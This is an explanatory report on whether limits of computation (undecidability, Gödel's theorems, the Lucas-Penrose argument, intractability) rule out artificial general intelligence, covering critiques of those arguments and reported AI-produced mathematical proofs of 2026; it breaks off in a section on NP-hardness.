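# Limits of computation as an argument against artificial general intelligence, and the charge of human exceptionalism

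## The dispute and its basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Researchers disagree about when such a machine will arrive, and some think it already has. A smaller group of philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists holds that it will never arrive because of the nature of computation. This report calls them skeptics, a term that does not include people who merely expect AGI to take another century.

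Their opponents reply that the brain is a physical object and is intelligent, and that nobody has shown why a computer could not do the same work. Some also suspect that the skeptics are protecting human exceptionalism, the belief that humans differ from everything else in kind and not only in degree.

One exchange between the two sides took place largely inside a single university. In 2022 the philosopher Barry Smith and the computer scientist Jobst Landgrebe published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. A notice from Smith's employer, the University at Buffalo, titled *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, summarizes their claim that AGI is "for mathematical reasons impossible". They argue that the brain is a complex system, meaning that its parts keep changing the way they affect each other. To build a machine with human-level intelligence, engineers would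 have to emulate that system in software. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this is impossible because no mathematics can predict such a system well enough to emulate it. They compare the hope of AGI to the hope of perpetual motion.

Smith's Buffalo colleague William Rapaport, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), was not persuaded. Perpetual motion contradicts known physical laws, and he sees no law that AGI would break. He also asks why the emulation has to be so exact. Human drivers are far from perfect, and they get around. People cope with language in all its complexity, so why couldn't a machine? Do we have, he asks, "some mysterious, vitalistic ability that AGIs cannot have?" (Vitalism is the abandoned theory that living things contain some non-physical spirit.)

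That last question is a mild form of the charge of exceptionalism. It is also a fair question about the argument, whatever Landgrebe and Smith think of humanity. If machines cannot handle the complexity, the skeptic needs to explain how the brain can. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain is not a machine of any kind, so limits on machines do not apply to it.

### Algorithms and universal machines

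Judging claims like these requires knowing what a computer can do in principle, which starts with the idea of an algorithm. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), gives four conditions for one. The instructions must be exact and finite in number. If followed without error, they must produce the result in a finite number of steps. A person must be able to carry them out with only paper and pencil, and they must require no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets these conditions, but "Think of a good opening line" does not, because it takes ingenuity.

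When the English mathematician Alan Turing took up the subject in 1936, a "computer" was a person who did this sort of work for a living. Turing reduced the job to its basic parts. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, as long as it needs to be, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A fixed table gives, for each state and symbol, what to write, where to move and which state to enter next. Here is a complete machine that determines whether the number of strokes in a row is even or odd. It starts in the state Even, on the leftmost stroke.

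| State | Symbol under the head | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | stroke | move right | Odd |
| Odd | stroke | move right | Even |
| Even | blank | write E | stop |
| Odd | blank | write O | stop |

Given three strokes, the machine goes from Even to Odd to Even to Odd, reaches the blank, writes O and stops, without ever counting to three.

The table is itself a string of symbols, so one can write it on a tape. Turing showed that one machine with a fixed table can read a description of any other Turing machine, along with that machine's input, and do whatever that machine would have done. This universal Turing machine records the other machine's state and position, looks up the matching line of the description, makes the change, and repeats. A laptop is also a universal Turing machine, except that its memory is finite.

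In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Turing extended the point from tape machines to all machines that jump from one definite state to another. A digital computer with enough storage can mimic any such machine, if speed is ignored. Turing's simple example was a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. A table of six entries describes how it moves. The Manchester computer of the day was the same type of machine, but had about 2^165,000 states instead of three.

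Hardware matters little in this dispute because digital computers are universal. If one can do a task, any other can do it with the right program, enough memory and enough time. A better chip will not help with a task that no Turing machine can do. As Rapaport (2022) points out in *Will AI Succeed?*, neural networks can also be written in the Turing machine's minimal language, so switching to them from hand-written rules will not help either.

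### The Church-Turing thesis, and a different claim about physics

According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached it independently in the mid-1930s. Almost all logicians accept it, though there is no generally accepted proof, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion and "Turing machine" is an exact one. Their confidence comes partly from Turing's analysis of what a human clerk does, and partly from the fact that every attempt to make the informal notion precise has picked out the same class of functions.

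The Church-Turing thesis is easily read as claiming more than it does. Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, describes the usual reading, on which a proof that no Turing machine can compute some function sets an absolute limit on computing agents. Copeland objects that the thesis concerns a person working by rote. It leaves open whether a physical device built on other principles could do more. It also leaves open what people can do when they are not working by rote, since the definition of a mechanical procedure excludes insight. Neither optimists nor skeptics can therefore use it to settle whether computers can match human thought. Copeland's objection changes little for the machines in today's data centers, because they are digital computers and the limits on Turing machines apply to them in full.

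The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a much bolder claim, and it is about nature. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He had in mind a universal quantum computer rather than a Turing machine, which works in discrete steps and so cannot perfectly reproduce the continuously varying quantities of classical physics. Copeland discusses a more modest version, on which an ordinary universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. Whether even this version is true is an open question, and Hassabis and Manyika (2026) treat it as open. In their conversation, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says we would learn something about the nature of reality from the answer.

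A brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle holds, some program could reproduce what a brain does, and the only open question would be how much computation that takes. This conclusion depends on the claim about physics, which skeptics such as Landgrebe and Smith have no reason to grant. People often attribute the conclusion to Church's thesis instead. The philosopher John Searle, best known for an argument against thinking computers, wrote in 1992 that the possibility of simulating a brain follows "trivially" from that thesis, but Copeland shows that it does not.

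### Minds, abilities and universal problem-solvers

Searle could concede a lot about simulation because he was attacking a different claim, which he called "strong AI", that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. AGI is defined by abilities, so a machine that did everything a good lawyer or chemist does, but understood none of it, would not refute anything Searle believed. Confusingly, many people also use "strong AI" to mean human-level ability. Turing had already chosen to focus on ability in 1950. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and asked instead whether a machine could pass for a human in a typed conversation.

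Even setting aside the question of minds, people disagree widely about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. A skeptic writing in the online publication The Hinternet first took AGI to be a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Readers objected, and he conceded that AGI's defenders mean a system that can *learn* to perform any such task. It need not already know Karakalpak, a Central Asian language, if it can learn it. Landgrebe and Smith require far more, writing that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people at complex tasks in natural surroundings. Rapaport would accept a machine whose ability falls somewhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith's standard is much easier to call unreachable, but it is doubtful that humans meet it either.

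The word "general" is also disputed. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", arguing that human intelligence is itself highly specialized. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. A universal intelligence could solve every problem, which humans can't do.

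Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, collects examples of what people cannot do. In a thought experiment of LeCun's, the million or so nerve fibers that run from one eye to the brain are shuffled in infancy into a fixed random order. All the information still gets through, but LeCun is sure the brain would never learn to see properly. In another example, people are quite good at finding the shortest tour of points on a map, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. Yampolskiy reserves "AGI" for an agent that can learn anything any other agent can, and so concludes that humans are not general intelligences, although they are the standard case under the ordinary definition.

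Hassabis defended human generality by calling brains "approximate Turing Machines", able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This is weak support, because a 1980s home computer was also an approximate Turing machine but was not a general intelligence. His distinction between general and universal intelligence is still right. A proof that no computer can solve every problem of some type shows that computers are not universal. To count against AGI, it needs the further premise that humans can solve them all.

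### What kind of impossible

The strongest claim a skeptic can make is that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle, meaning that no machine could achieve it even with unlimited time and memory. The model for this kind of impossibility is the halting problem, the task of determining, for every program, whether it will ever stop. There is a proof that no program can do this.

A weaker claim is that AGI is infeasible in practice. Rapaport gives the example of perfect chess. An algorithm for it exists, which works through every move and every reply, but running it would take more time and space than the universe has. Computers still beat the world champion, using methods that play very well but not perfectly.

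The weakest claim is that present methods will not produce AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, both LeCun and Hassabis said large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it. But he is not skeptical of AGI itself. The Decoder reported later that year that he thinks it is possible within five years.

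Arguments tend to shift between these claims. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility "for a priori reasons of mathematics". Rapaport finds that their evidence is mostly a survey of existing methods and their failures, which supports only what he calls an "Epistemic Cannot" (we know of no way) and not a "Logical Cannot" (there is no way). Landgrebe and Smith try to close this gap by saying that the missing mathematics would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled such an advance out. This is a reason for pessimism, perhaps a decent one, but not a proof. Critics also confuse the claims when they treat a new model's success as an answer to all of them. It refutes the claim that present methods will fail at that task, but not an argument about the resources needed or about impossibility in principle. Turing avoided this confusion by asking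 only whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well".

Skeptics appeal to four kinds of limit:

- **Undecidability:** for some classes of yes-or-no questions, no single algorithm gives the right answer every time.
- **Intractability:** some problems have a solution whose cost grows so fast with their size that nobody could ever pay it.
- **Unmodelability:** some systems, perhaps including the brain, behave in ways that no mathematical model can predict closely enough to reproduce.
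- **The gap between symbols and meaning:** a program handles symbols by their shape alone, and no amount of that, the skeptic says, adds up to understanding.

If undecidability applied to human thought, AGI would be impossible in principle, whereas intractability would make it infeasible at most. The argument from meaning is directed at strong AI, so it could be entirely correct even if AGI were built.

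Rapaport thinks that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that cognition, his word for perception, reasoning, language and the rest, is uncomputable, because computability is a mathematical notion. One shows that a task is computable by writing a program and comparing its behavior with a human's, but failing to write one does not show that the task is uncomputable. To show that, one typically assumes that the program exists and derives a contradiction, as in the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable. No proof that cognition is uncomputable has won general acceptance, and Rapaport infers that there is currently no reason to believe AI will not succeed.

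This goes too far. He says himself that a computable mind might be as far out of practical reach as perfect chess, so his argument doesn't count against skeptics who say that artificial general intelligence would take too much computation. He also grants that "cognition" is an informal notion, about which nobody can prove a theorem, so on his own terms the proof he demands cannot exist for cognition as a whole. And logicians accept the Church-Turing thesis without a proof. Turing said of a closely related claim that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". If reasons short of proof are enough to accept that thesis, skeptics may offer such reasons too.

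But anyone who claims impossibility in principle has to do what Rapaport asks, which is to pick one aspect of thought, define it exactly, and derive a contradiction from the assumption that it is computable. Skeptics have come closest to doing this with the ability to do mathematics.

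## Undecidability and the argument from Gödel's theorem

The argument rests on two theorems from the 1930s. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of rules can produce every truth of arithmetic. Both theorems are about rules and machines, so a skeptic who wants to show that minds differ from machines has to add a premise about what people can do, and most of the argument's problems are in that premise.

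### The halting problem

Suppose a programmer had a program H that takes the text of any program and an input for it, always finishes, and correctly prints either "stops" or "runs forever". She could use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program, D uses H to predict what that program would do with its own text as input. D then loops forever if H prints "stops", and stops if H prints "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H prints about it, so H is wrong and no such program can exist.

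The proof assumes nothing about how H works, so it holds for neural networks too. (Some researchers have since used the same trick to argue that language models must sometimes make things up.)

But the theorem only rules out a predictor that is right about every program. Zhang (2026) points out in *What AI Cannot Solve* that such limits "do not make every individual instance unsolvable". Many are easy. A machine that moves right along a row of strokes until it reaches a blank will stop, because the row ends. Others are very hard. A program that searches for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is greater than 2, and stops only if it finds some, will never stop. Nobody could prove this for more than three centuries, until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s.

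There is no sign that people are perfect predictors either. Fermat's program is a few lines long, and it defeated mathematicians for 350 years.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a list of axioms plus rules of inference so exact that a machine can check whether each line of a proof follows. The standard system for whole numbers, Peano arithmetic, has axioms for addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is that any consistent formal system S that covers basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor refuted. (For the "nor refuted" half, Gödel needed slightly more than consistency. The logician Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

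Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, much as a computer stores text as digits. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, so a statement such as "S has no proof of formula number n" is a statement about numbers, which S can express. Next he needed a sentence about its own provability. Take this formula, which has a blank marked x:

*S has no proof of the sentence you get by putting the number x into formula number x.*

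The formula has a number of its own, say 5,000 (the real one would be enormous). Put 5,000 into the blank and call the result G:

*S has no proof of the sentence you get by putting the number 5,000 into formula number 5,000.*

Formula number 5,000 is the formula with the blank, and filling the blank with 5,000 gives G. So G is true if and only if S has no proof of G.

Suppose S did prove G. That proof would have a number, and S could prove by calculation that this number encodes a proof of G. This would refute G, so S would have both proved and refuted G. If S is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

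G is an ordinary mathematical statement. It is equivalent to the claim that a program searching through all the proofs in S for a proof of G never halts, and also to the claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions.

The reasoning above shows that if S is consistent, then G is true. S can prove this conditional too. A consistent S therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it makes the skeptic's argument much harder to defend.

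### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, wrote that Gödel's theorem "seems to me to prove that Mechanism is false", mechanism being the view that minds are machines. In numbered premises, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of basic operations and starting assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system S.
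2. A machine equivalent to a human mind must be able to do arithmetic, and must be consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, S has a sentence G that it cannot prove, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
4. A human being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So the mind is not equivalent to that machine, and since the same goes for any other machine, the mind is not a machine.

Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies to machines directly. Lucas (2003), looking back on the debate in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, says he chose Gödel's theorem because it gave him "something more". Gödel's theorem supplies, among other things, a particular sentence that a person can apparently recognize as true.

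The obvious repair is to add G to the machine's axioms. Lucas replies that this makes a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence. One can also add a rule that generates Gödel sentences forever, but the enlarged system still has one that the rule misses. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first names a definite machine, and Lucas then finds something that a mind can do and the machine cannot.

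Lucas's conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests. He expected machines to reproduce any given piece of intelligent behavior and to outdo people in most respects, and he called the question they could not answer "rather niggling, even trivial". AGI requires the ability to perform only almost all cognitive tasks, so a machine that could do everything a human can except assert its own Gödel sentence would easily qualify. Even a sound version of Lucas's argument would therefore refute the claim that the mind is a computer without showing that AGI is impossible.

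Lucas also conceded that a very complicated artifact might one day have a mind of its own, but said it would then "cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act". He therefore objects only to artificial minds that are Turing machines. His concession doesn't cover today's AI, which runs on digital computers. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (2020), the logician Stanisław Krajewski accepts the premise that such machines amount to formal systems. Adding randomness doesn't change that, as long as the random choices are only among permitted steps.

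### Do people escape the limit?

Turing had answered a version of the argument in 1950. He granted that every machine has questions it cannot answer correctly, but said people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that a person who catches one machine in an error has not beaten all machines at once, since another machine may answer correctly. He also suspected that many of his opponents liked to think of humans as superior.

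Lucas has a good reply to the remark about beating all machines. He is trying to show only that minds are different from machines, not that they are superior, and one difference from each proposed machine is enough. Turing's demand for a proof is harder to meet. C. H. Whiteley illustrated the difficulty in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* discusses. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. Nobody would infer from this that other people have a power of mind that Lucas lacks.

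The American philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the premise that people are consistent, suggesting that they might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including G, and Gödel's theorem does not limit it. Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves, but withdraw one of the two statements when they notice, whereas a truly inconsistent system would keep both and assert anything at all.

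That describes people's intentions well enough, but a contradiction can stay hidden for a long time. The logician Gottlob Frege based his life's work on axioms that turned out to be inconsistent. Alfred Kempe's mistaken proof of the four-color theorem stood for 11 years. Putnam also pointed out, decades later, that mathematicians change their minds about what they have proved, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to a program that does the same. Krajewski and many of Lucas's other critics nonetheless find it implausible that people are fundamentally inconsistent. They can grant Lucas this point because the premise that people can see the truth of G is much weaker.

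### Seeing that the sentence is true

Anyone who follows Gödel's proof learns that *if* S is consistent, then G is true. To conclude that G is true, a person must also know that S is consistent, and Putnam objected that people may be unable to know this even when it is true. Krajewski gives the example of NF, a set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. When Krajewski wrote, its consistency was an open question, and "standing outside the system", in Lucas's phrase, had not helped anyone find the answer.

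When S is a familiar system such as Peano arithmetic, we can see that G is true. A mathematician thinks of the whole numbers, 0, 1, 2 and so on, and observes that all the axioms are true of them and that the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. So everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true, and it does not prove the false statement "0 = 1". An inconsistent system would prove "0 = 1", so Peano arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem G is true.

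A program that prints every theorem of standard set theory, one after another, can go through the same reasoning. In set theory one can define the set of whole numbers, define truth for arithmetical sentences about that set, and prove that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are all true and that its rules preserve truth. Every step of the mathematician's reasoning has a counterpart in set theory, so the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, translated into the language of sets, is a theorem that the program will eventually print. The program is therefore "outside" Peano arithmetic in the same sense that the mathematician is.

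Lucas would point out that the program has its own Gödel sentence, the one for set theory. To see that this sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that set theory is consistent. Most mathematicians believe it is, partly because they have some picture of what sets are like and partly because no one has found a contradiction in a century of use. A program with stronger axioms can prove that set theory is consistent, though those axioms are easier to doubt. At each level, both the person and the program can establish the Gödel sentence of a weaker system only by relying on stronger assumptions.

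Lucas's favorite defense is that he does not have to establish a machine's consistency himself, because a mechanist who seriously offers it as a model of the mind vouches for its consistency. Krajewski replies that no algorithm can pick out the consistent machines, or even list them all. A mechanist who could be relied on to offer only consistent machines would therefore already have a power that no machine has, which is what Lucas set out to prove.

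### Not knowing which machine one is

Even if people are consistent and know it, they would need to know their own program to write down their own Gödel sentence. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a system equal to human mathematical ability might be too complex for anyone to understand. Lucas's argument therefore leaves open, he said, that each of us is a machine but cannot tell which one. Lucas answered that computers and other mathematicians could help him work out the sentence.

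Help of this kind may give him the sentence, but not the knowledge that it is true. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) considers a computer simulation of a whole brain. It would be a huge program that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no", not a tidy set of axioms. A result in logic guarantees that some set of axioms and rules is equivalent to the program, but these might be as hard to understand as the simulation itself. Trained neural networks already present the same problem. Their engineers have every number in the network, but cannot tell from those numbers whether everything it would assert about arithmetic is consistent.

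Krajewski imagines a civilization of robots on the moon that evolves for many generations, until a robot called Luke is born whose mathematical ability exactly equals Lucas's. Nobody designed Luke, and his program is too intricate for anyone to understand, so Lucas cannot establish that Luke is consistent and cannot claim to see that Luke's Gödel sentence is true. He can say only that it is true if Luke is consistent. Luke can say the same about himself and about Lucas, and would probably be tempted to claim that he was better than any human.

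### Krajewski's proof

Krajewski also has a more aggressive reply, which needs no assumption about whether people are consistent. Number all the Turing machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and suppose that Lucas has a method for answering them. For machine Mₙ, the method gives an arithmetical sentence F(n). Krajewski asks only three things of it:

- F is computable, meaning that Lucas follows a definite procedure, which may give no answer for some machines.
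- F gives an answer for every consistent machine.
- When Mₙ is consistent, F(n) is a sentence that Mₙ does not produce.

F's answers don't even have to be true. Let A be the set of all the answers F gives. Because F is computable, some machine Mₖ produces exactly the sentences in A. If A were consistent, Mₖ would be a consistent machine, so F would give an answer for it, F(k), that Mₖ does not produce. But F(k) is in A, and Mₖ produces everything in A. A is therefore inconsistent, and anyone who relies on such a method is committed to contradicting himself.

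No procedure can recognize exactly the consistent machines, so any procedure that gives an answer for all of them will sometimes give one for an inconsistent machine too. An inconsistent machine proves its own Gödel sentence, which makes that sentence false, so Lucas is wrong to declare it true.

Some readers object that Krajewski begs the question by assuming that Lucas's method is computable. He replies that Lucas's answers do come from a recipe, and that Lucas would be assuming what he needs to prove if he appealed to some uncomputable insight instead. This is fair, but the theorem only counts against the recipe. A more cautious Lucas could answer only when he had good reason to think a machine consistent, and might never contradict himself. He would then have no answer to some of the consistent machines, and for all he knows he is one of those.

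### Penrose's second argument

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in a popular book of 1989, *The Emperor's New Mind*, and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Much of the second book argues that no system which people could *know* to be sound captures their mathematical reasoning. (A sound system proves only truths.) Chalmers agrees, and sees no threat to AI in it, because people might be a sound system without being able to tell that the system is sound. But he found a better argument deep in the book, which most reviewers had missed. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

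1. Suppose that my powers of mathematical reasoning are exactly those of some formal system F. For short, "I am F".
2. I know that I am sound. So if I am F, then F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added as an axiom. Adding a truth to a sound system gives a sound system, so F′ is sound.
4. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
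6. But I have just worked out that it is true, using only my own reasoning and the supposition that I am F. Those are exactly the resources of F′, so F′ can prove it.
7. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. Since F could have been any formal system, no formal system captures my reasoning.

Penrose's version avoids the objection that defeated Lucas's. Penrose derives the soundness of F from his own soundness, so he doesn't have to inspect F to see that it is consistent.

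Chalmers thinks the mistake in Penrose's argument is the claim "I know that I am sound", which leads to a contradiction by itself. Using Gödel's construction, one can build a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence." If someone is certain that all her beliefs are true, she can reason that believing this sentence would make it false, and conclude that she does not believe it. But that is what the sentence amounts to, so she concludes that it is true, and now she believes it. The contradiction arises whether or not she is a computer. Penrose blames his contradiction on the supposition "I am F", but certainty about one's own soundness is enough to produce one. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound reasoners, but that they can never be completely certain of it.

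Penrose (1996) calls this far too drastic, since mathematicians do trust their methods of proof, and that trust should not be contradictory. In his view, the paradox arises only for a reasoner who may judge any sentence. He restricts his argument to claims that a given computation never halts, which excludes "I do not believe this sentence". He adds that he only has to suppose that he is F, not that he knows he is.

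Krajewski answers that the restriction does not save the argument. To get a contradiction, I need to know that the particular system F is sound. Knowing that I am sound gives me this only if I also know that I am F. Similarly, Lois Lane can know that Superman can fly without knowing that Clark Kent can. Krajewski also reports that the logician Peter Koellner wrote out the reasoning in a formal system with a symbol for "is known", and that strict versions of both Lucas's and Penrose's arguments fail in that system. Penrose has not conceded, but few logicians side with him.

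### What Gödel himself concluded

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and wanted to prove it. In a 1951 lecture he claimed only that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some problems about whole-number equations are "absolutely unsolvable", or both. By "absolutely unsolvable" he meant that no proof a human could conceive would settle them.

Suppose a consistent machine can prove exactly what people can ever prove about numbers. Its Gödel sentence is then true, but no human will ever prove it. That sentence can be written as the claim that some equation has no solutions. People can avoid unsolvable problems of this kind only if the mind surpasses every machine.

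Gödel ruled out unsolvable problems because he was convinced, independently of his theorem, that people can in principle answer every mathematical question. This is a very strong claim to make about an animal species. Someone who doesn't share his conviction can accept that some questions about equations are beyond us, and then the theorem gives no reason to think that we are not machines.

Gödel thought machines could never equal minds, but in 1972 he told the logician Hao Wang that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically. He said they would never be able to prove that it was equivalent, or that it produced only truths. AI developers don't need such a proof to build a system, because they train a network and then test what it can do. Gödel's position therefore leaves open the possibility of building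 an equivalent machine this way.

### Penrose's new physics

Penrose thinks the mind is within the scope of science. If people do something that no computation can do, and people are physical, then some physical process must be impossible to simulate on a computer. This contradicts the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Known quantum mechanics is not enough, because a quantum computer can compute only what a Turing machine can, though sometimes much faster. So he predicts a new theory that connects quantum mechanics with gravity and includes an uncomputable process. He suggests that this process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and that consciousness depends on it.

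The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects objections to Penrose's argument. The vision scientist Stanley Klein argued that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for delicate quantum effects to matter, and noted that Penrose treats neuron firing as an ordinary, non-quantum process. The philosopher Tim Maudlin doubted that the conclusion about physics would follow even if the logical argument worked. Chalmers saw no more reason for quantum events in microtubules to give rise to experience than for computations to do so.

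Penrose says he has other reasons for his physics, which can be separated from the argument from Gödel. *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, which calls that argument "a thoroughly dead horse", treats the quantum brain as an entirely separate issue. If biologists found an uncomputable process at work in neurons, that would be a serious objection to AGI on digital computers, and the objection would not depend on Gödel's theorem. Without the logical argument, though, there is not much reason to expect such a process.

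### The AI-written proofs of autumn 2026

Others inferred more from Gödel's theorem than Lucas did. Paul Rosenbloom concluded in his 1950 logic textbook that "some problems cannot be solved by machines, that is, brains are indispensable". The natural reading is that computers will handle the routine parts of mathematics and leave the deep ideas to people, a prediction that failed in the autumn of 2026.

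On October 6 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its AI systems. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method of approximation is as hard as solving the problem exactly. In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that the proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. In text messages that Aaronson reproduces on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she complained that the paper was close to unreadable and wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", a mathematical device unlike those that specialists had been using. She called it "alien craziness". Her description matters for the argument because it implies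 that the proof did not just rearrange known techniques. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumors of the proof and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

On November 23 Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square table, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row, with no two in the same column. The determinant is the same sum except that half of the products count as negative. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent if one may only add and multiply. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*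 (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps for an n × n table grows at least as fast as e raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. So a machine found a proof of a limit on efficient calculation, which is a type of theorem that skeptics often cite against machines.

The most famous result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Independent mathematicians ran it through several Lean proof-checkers, which verified every step (Williams, 2026, *An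 Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and Claude contributed a crucial suggestion late on. Because the proof was a collaboration, it is weaker evidence than the other two results of what machines can do alone.

Days later, on November 24, OpenAI released a proof that settles exactly how fast large tables of numbers can be multiplied, a question open since the late 1960s. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had never expected even a partial result in that direction to be much easier than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field. These results refute the claim that computers cannot find deep new mathematics.

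The Riemann proof also illustrates how little the halting problem rules out. A program can search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stop if it finds one. Until the proof, nobody knew whether that program would stop. A machine helped prove that it won't, although no machine can answer the question for all programs.

None of this bears on Lucas's claim, which was about the limit of any fixed system. He wrote in 1961 that machines could produce truths of arithmetic "far better than human beings can", and he would readily have accepted a machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis. Lean is a fixed system because every proof it accepts follows from the same short list of axioms and rules. If those are consistent, Lean has a Gödel sentence that neither an AI nor a human can prove from them. Either could establish the sentence by adding a stronger axiom, and the human would have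 no advantage in doing so.

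## Intractability and the claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned

Even if no theorem stops a computer from thinking in principle, the computation needed to build one that does might take too long. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved this for human-like AI built by machine learning. They concede most of what Lucas and Penrose disputed, accepting that thinking may be a form of computation and that some program would behave as people do. But they argue that nobody can find that program in a realistic amount of time.

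### Polynomial and exponential growth

Whether anyone can afford a computation depends mostly on how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. If the steps grow like a fixed power of n, such as n³, the growth is polynomial. If each extra unit of size multiplies the number of steps, as with 2ⁿ, the growth is exponential. These are the running times on a computer that performs a billion steps a second:

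| Size n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps little against exponential growth. A computer a thousand times faster could solve a problem of size 60 in the 13 days that the original computer needs for size 50. Computer scientists therefore call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time. The definition is crude, since it includes algorithms that take n¹⁰⁰ steps, which are far too slow to use, but the powers found in practice are usually small.

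### NP-hardness and reductions

Suppose someone is planning a party under conditions such as "invite Ann or Bob" and "do not invite both Bob and Carla". With 100 possible guests there are 2¹⁰⁰ guest lists, and deciding whether any of them meets all the conditions is an example of the satisfiability problem. Checking a proposed list is quick, but nobody has a method that always finds a valid list quickly whenever one exists.

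P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. (The VP ≠ VNP proofs of November 2026 settled an algebraic analogue of this question.) The intractability claims below all depend on this belief.

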